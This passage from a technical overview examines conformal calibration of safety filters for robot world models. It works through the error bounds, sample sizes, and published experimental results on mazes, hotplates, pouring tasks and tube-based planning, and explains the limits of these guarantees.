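With δ = 0.02 and n = 49, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 49 scores, say 0.31. The filter accepts a new unsafe action only if it scores below 0.31, which would make it the lowest of all 50. If all 50 actions come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the filter accepts the new one is 1 in 50, or 2%. This holds for any number of pixels and any quality of network, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

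The calibration assumes that the 50 actions are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*).

With fewer than 49 unsafe examples, k would be 0, and the filter would have to refuse every action. In general, n must be at least 1/δ − 1 to avoid this. A better rule would not help much. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how well any rule can do if it uses only the order of the scores. With 24 unsafe examples and δ = 0.02, any such rule must refuse at least half of the safe actions.

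### What the 2% leaves out

The 2% is an average over all the sets of 49 unsafe actions that the designer might collect. A real filter uses only one set, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too high. A formula in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a 37% chance that the filter accepts more than 2% of unsafe actions, and an 8% chance that it accepts more than 5%. To be 95% sure that one particular filter stays within 2%, the designer needs 149 unsafe examples, with the lowest score again as the threshold.

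The bound also covers only one decision. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the filter accepts each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Luo and colleagues point out that errors in successive decisions may be correlated. A filter that misses an obstacle now will probably miss it again a moment later. Whatever the correlation, the chance of accepting at least one of the ten cannot exceed 20%, so a designer who wants to limit that chance to 2% can set δ to 0.2% for each decision. This requires at least 499 unsafe examples.

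Finally, the unsafe actions encountered in use must resemble those in the calibration set. Learning makes this less likely because it changes the policy. A planner can do the same without further learning, since it searches for actions that look good and may find the filter's errors more often than choosing actions at random would.

### Dangers that the images do not show

Calibration cannot add information that the images lack. Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the images do not show whether the system is violating the constraint now. In their hotplate experiment, for example, the images do not show the temperature of the wax. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it has happened but not beforehand, as when rice spills from an opaque bottle.

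Kim and colleagues measure how much uncertainty about current safety an image removes. This measure can find estimation gaps but misses prediction gaps. In the bottle task, colour images removed about 96% of the uncertainty, because a spill is easy to see. Kim and colleagues therefore also check whether the world model correctly predicts the outcome 16 steps ahead. The image-only model and the model with a touch sensor were both right about 98% of the time, but the many easy cases hid a difference between them. When the two disagreed, the model with touch was right in about 75% of cases.

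An estimation gap can cause a safety policy to learn unsafe behaviour, as a vehicle simulation shows. The vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but looks burnt in colour images only after it leaves. With both colour and infrared images, the safety policy steered the vehicle out before it overheated. With colour images alone, the policy learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, where the damage never became visible.

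For the wax, extra sensors during training solved part of the problem. Kim and colleagues trained a model that received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the infrared images. Its safety policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials, whereas the ordinary image-only policy usually left it on the hotplate. But the new policy lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, usually earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not detect when the wax was getting too hot.

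For the bottle, conformal calibration with 50 recorded spills and δ = 0.12 set the threshold at the sixth-lowest spill probability predicted for those spills. Each filter refused any motion at or above its threshold, which was 2% for the image-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. With a full bottle, each filter allowed 7 spills in 50 trials (14%), close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the image-only filter allowed the motion in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%.

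Both filters let through the same share of spills, but the one with less information refused more harmless motions. No amount of calibration data would fix this because, as Luo and colleagues explain, no threshold can separate safe actions from unsafe ones if they receive similar scores.

### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues measure this overlap directly from the latent. They group similar latents and actions into cells because recorded data almost never contain two states with exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe action.

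Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. The first cell contains 40 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second contains 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and the third contains 10 safe and 20 unsafe. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe action. It can accept the first, so the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse is 60%. The general proof uses the same count for any number of cells.

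A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so it can refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap implies. The overlap also depends on cell size, because a single unsafe action places every safe action in its cell in the overlap.

In the experiment, a ball moved through a simulated U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders received two consecutive images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed where the block was. When the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. An action counted as unsafe if it led to a collision, even one during braking.

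Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- In the plain design, the world model learns without safety labels. A classifier then learns to predict safety from the world model's latent.
- In the joint design, the world model learns to predict the safety labels as well as the next latent.
- In the separate design, a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone and gives the filter its own latent of 20 numbers. The world model stays unchanged.

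They trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it with δ = 0.02, using one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes. The threshold was the 11th-lowest score.

| | Plain | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the cause | 15% | 12% | 3% |

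The two rates of 2.1% are within statistical error of the 2% target, so all three filters met it. But the plain filter accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Most unsafe actions involved walls, and the filter could reject those using the ball's position, which kept its overall error rate low. The bound applies to unsafe actions as a whole, so a filter can meet it and still miss nearly all cases of a rare kind of danger.

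To check whether the latents contained any information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The plain filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The joint filter was right about both scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the separate filter in 86%. The block was visible in the images, but the plain encoder had discarded it, and adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped.

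The share of safe actions refused also depends on the classifier and on the required level δ. When the same small classifier received the true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of the safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. At δ = 0.002, the plain, joint and separate filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of the safe actions, while at δ = 0.2 all three refused about 4%.

Mootz and colleagues then let a planner steer the ball to a goal while each filter checked its actions. The first two columns of results cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the last two cover all 150.

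| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Plain | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other filters, partly because balls that stopped early under those filters had fewer chances to hit anything. The comparison is not perfectly even, because here the separate design used the classifier trained together with its encoder.

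The results come from one environment and one world model, with a single training run each for the plain and joint designs. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% bound does not formally cover the actions the planner proposed. The filter also protects the system only if the backup policy works. Braking is safe in this maze, but a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate cannot make the wax safe by stopping.

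### From one action to a whole plan

A bound on single decisions guarantees little about a plan with many steps. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to bound the world model's prediction errors over a whole plan of T steps. The calibration gives an ellipsoid that contains the error of any one prediction with probability at least 1 − δ/T. For a ten-step plan with δ = 0.1, each error has at most a 1% chance of falling outside its ellipsoid, so the chance that at least one does is at most 10%, even if the errors are correlated.

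The planner then computes a tube around the planned path. The tube contains every latent the system could reach if all the errors stay inside their ellipsoids, given the controller's corrections along the way. The whole tube must lie where a separate classifier labels the latents safe. It must also stay in a region that covers 90% of the calibration latents, which keeps the plan close to the calibration data.

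The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all latents and actions stay inside their tubes for T steps. It does not guarantee that the robot avoids failure with that probability, because it does not account for the classifier's errors. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately on rendered images of violations, which gives a bound for one new violation of the same kind. The theorem also assumes that a linear approximation describes how deviations from the plan develop, and it covers only one plan, although the robot replans at every step.

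In the experiments, the calibration error level was 10% for two tasks and 40% for the third, in which two arms moved a rope. The theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube if the 40% applies to a whole plan, and guarantees nothing for a ten-step plan if it applies to each step. According to the appendix, the calibration data also came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the model had trained on those exact transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than in use.

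The tubes still helped in simulation. The table shows the share of runs without a violation, from about 35 runs per method and task.

| Task | With tubes | Same constraints, no tubes | Latent reachability filter | No safety method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint out of a forbidden range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Carry a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Move a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

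With tubes, the robot also completed the task safely in 89% to 100% of runs. Even so, 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 8%. Each latent had 10 or 24 numbers, and planning took less than 0.7 seconds per step. The researchers also tested their planner on real robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

### When use stops resembling calibration

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, adjust the filter while the robot is running. At each step, they compare the latent that the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. The filter then searches within a certain radius of the next predicted latent and uses the lowest safety value it finds. After each step, it updates a number αₜ that determines the radius:

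αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the intended share of misses, and λ sets how fast the filter adapts. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next radius larger. For any data, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT). With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this bound is 17/T, so the share of misses is at most 37% after 100 steps and at most about 22% after 1,000.

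This is a long-run average, so the misses could all come at the most dangerous moments. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to keep the filter from searching among meaningless latents, and setting the cap again requires exchangeability. With their real-robot settings, the combined theorem gives a 75% chance that the share of misses is at most 45% plus 17/T. A miss is a large prediction error, not a failure, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

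The method did detect errors that others missed. In one simulation, a slippery area made a car move 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The networks in the uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues continued to make similar predictions, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the prediction errors and steered the car away in time. In tests with a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative when the camera images arrived late.

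Cao and Bansal acknowledge that a filter's recovery actions can break exchangeability by taking the robot to situations missing from the calibration data. To restore the original bound after a change of policy, the designer would have to calibrate again. At the 2% level, this requires at least 49 unsafe actions representative of the new policy.
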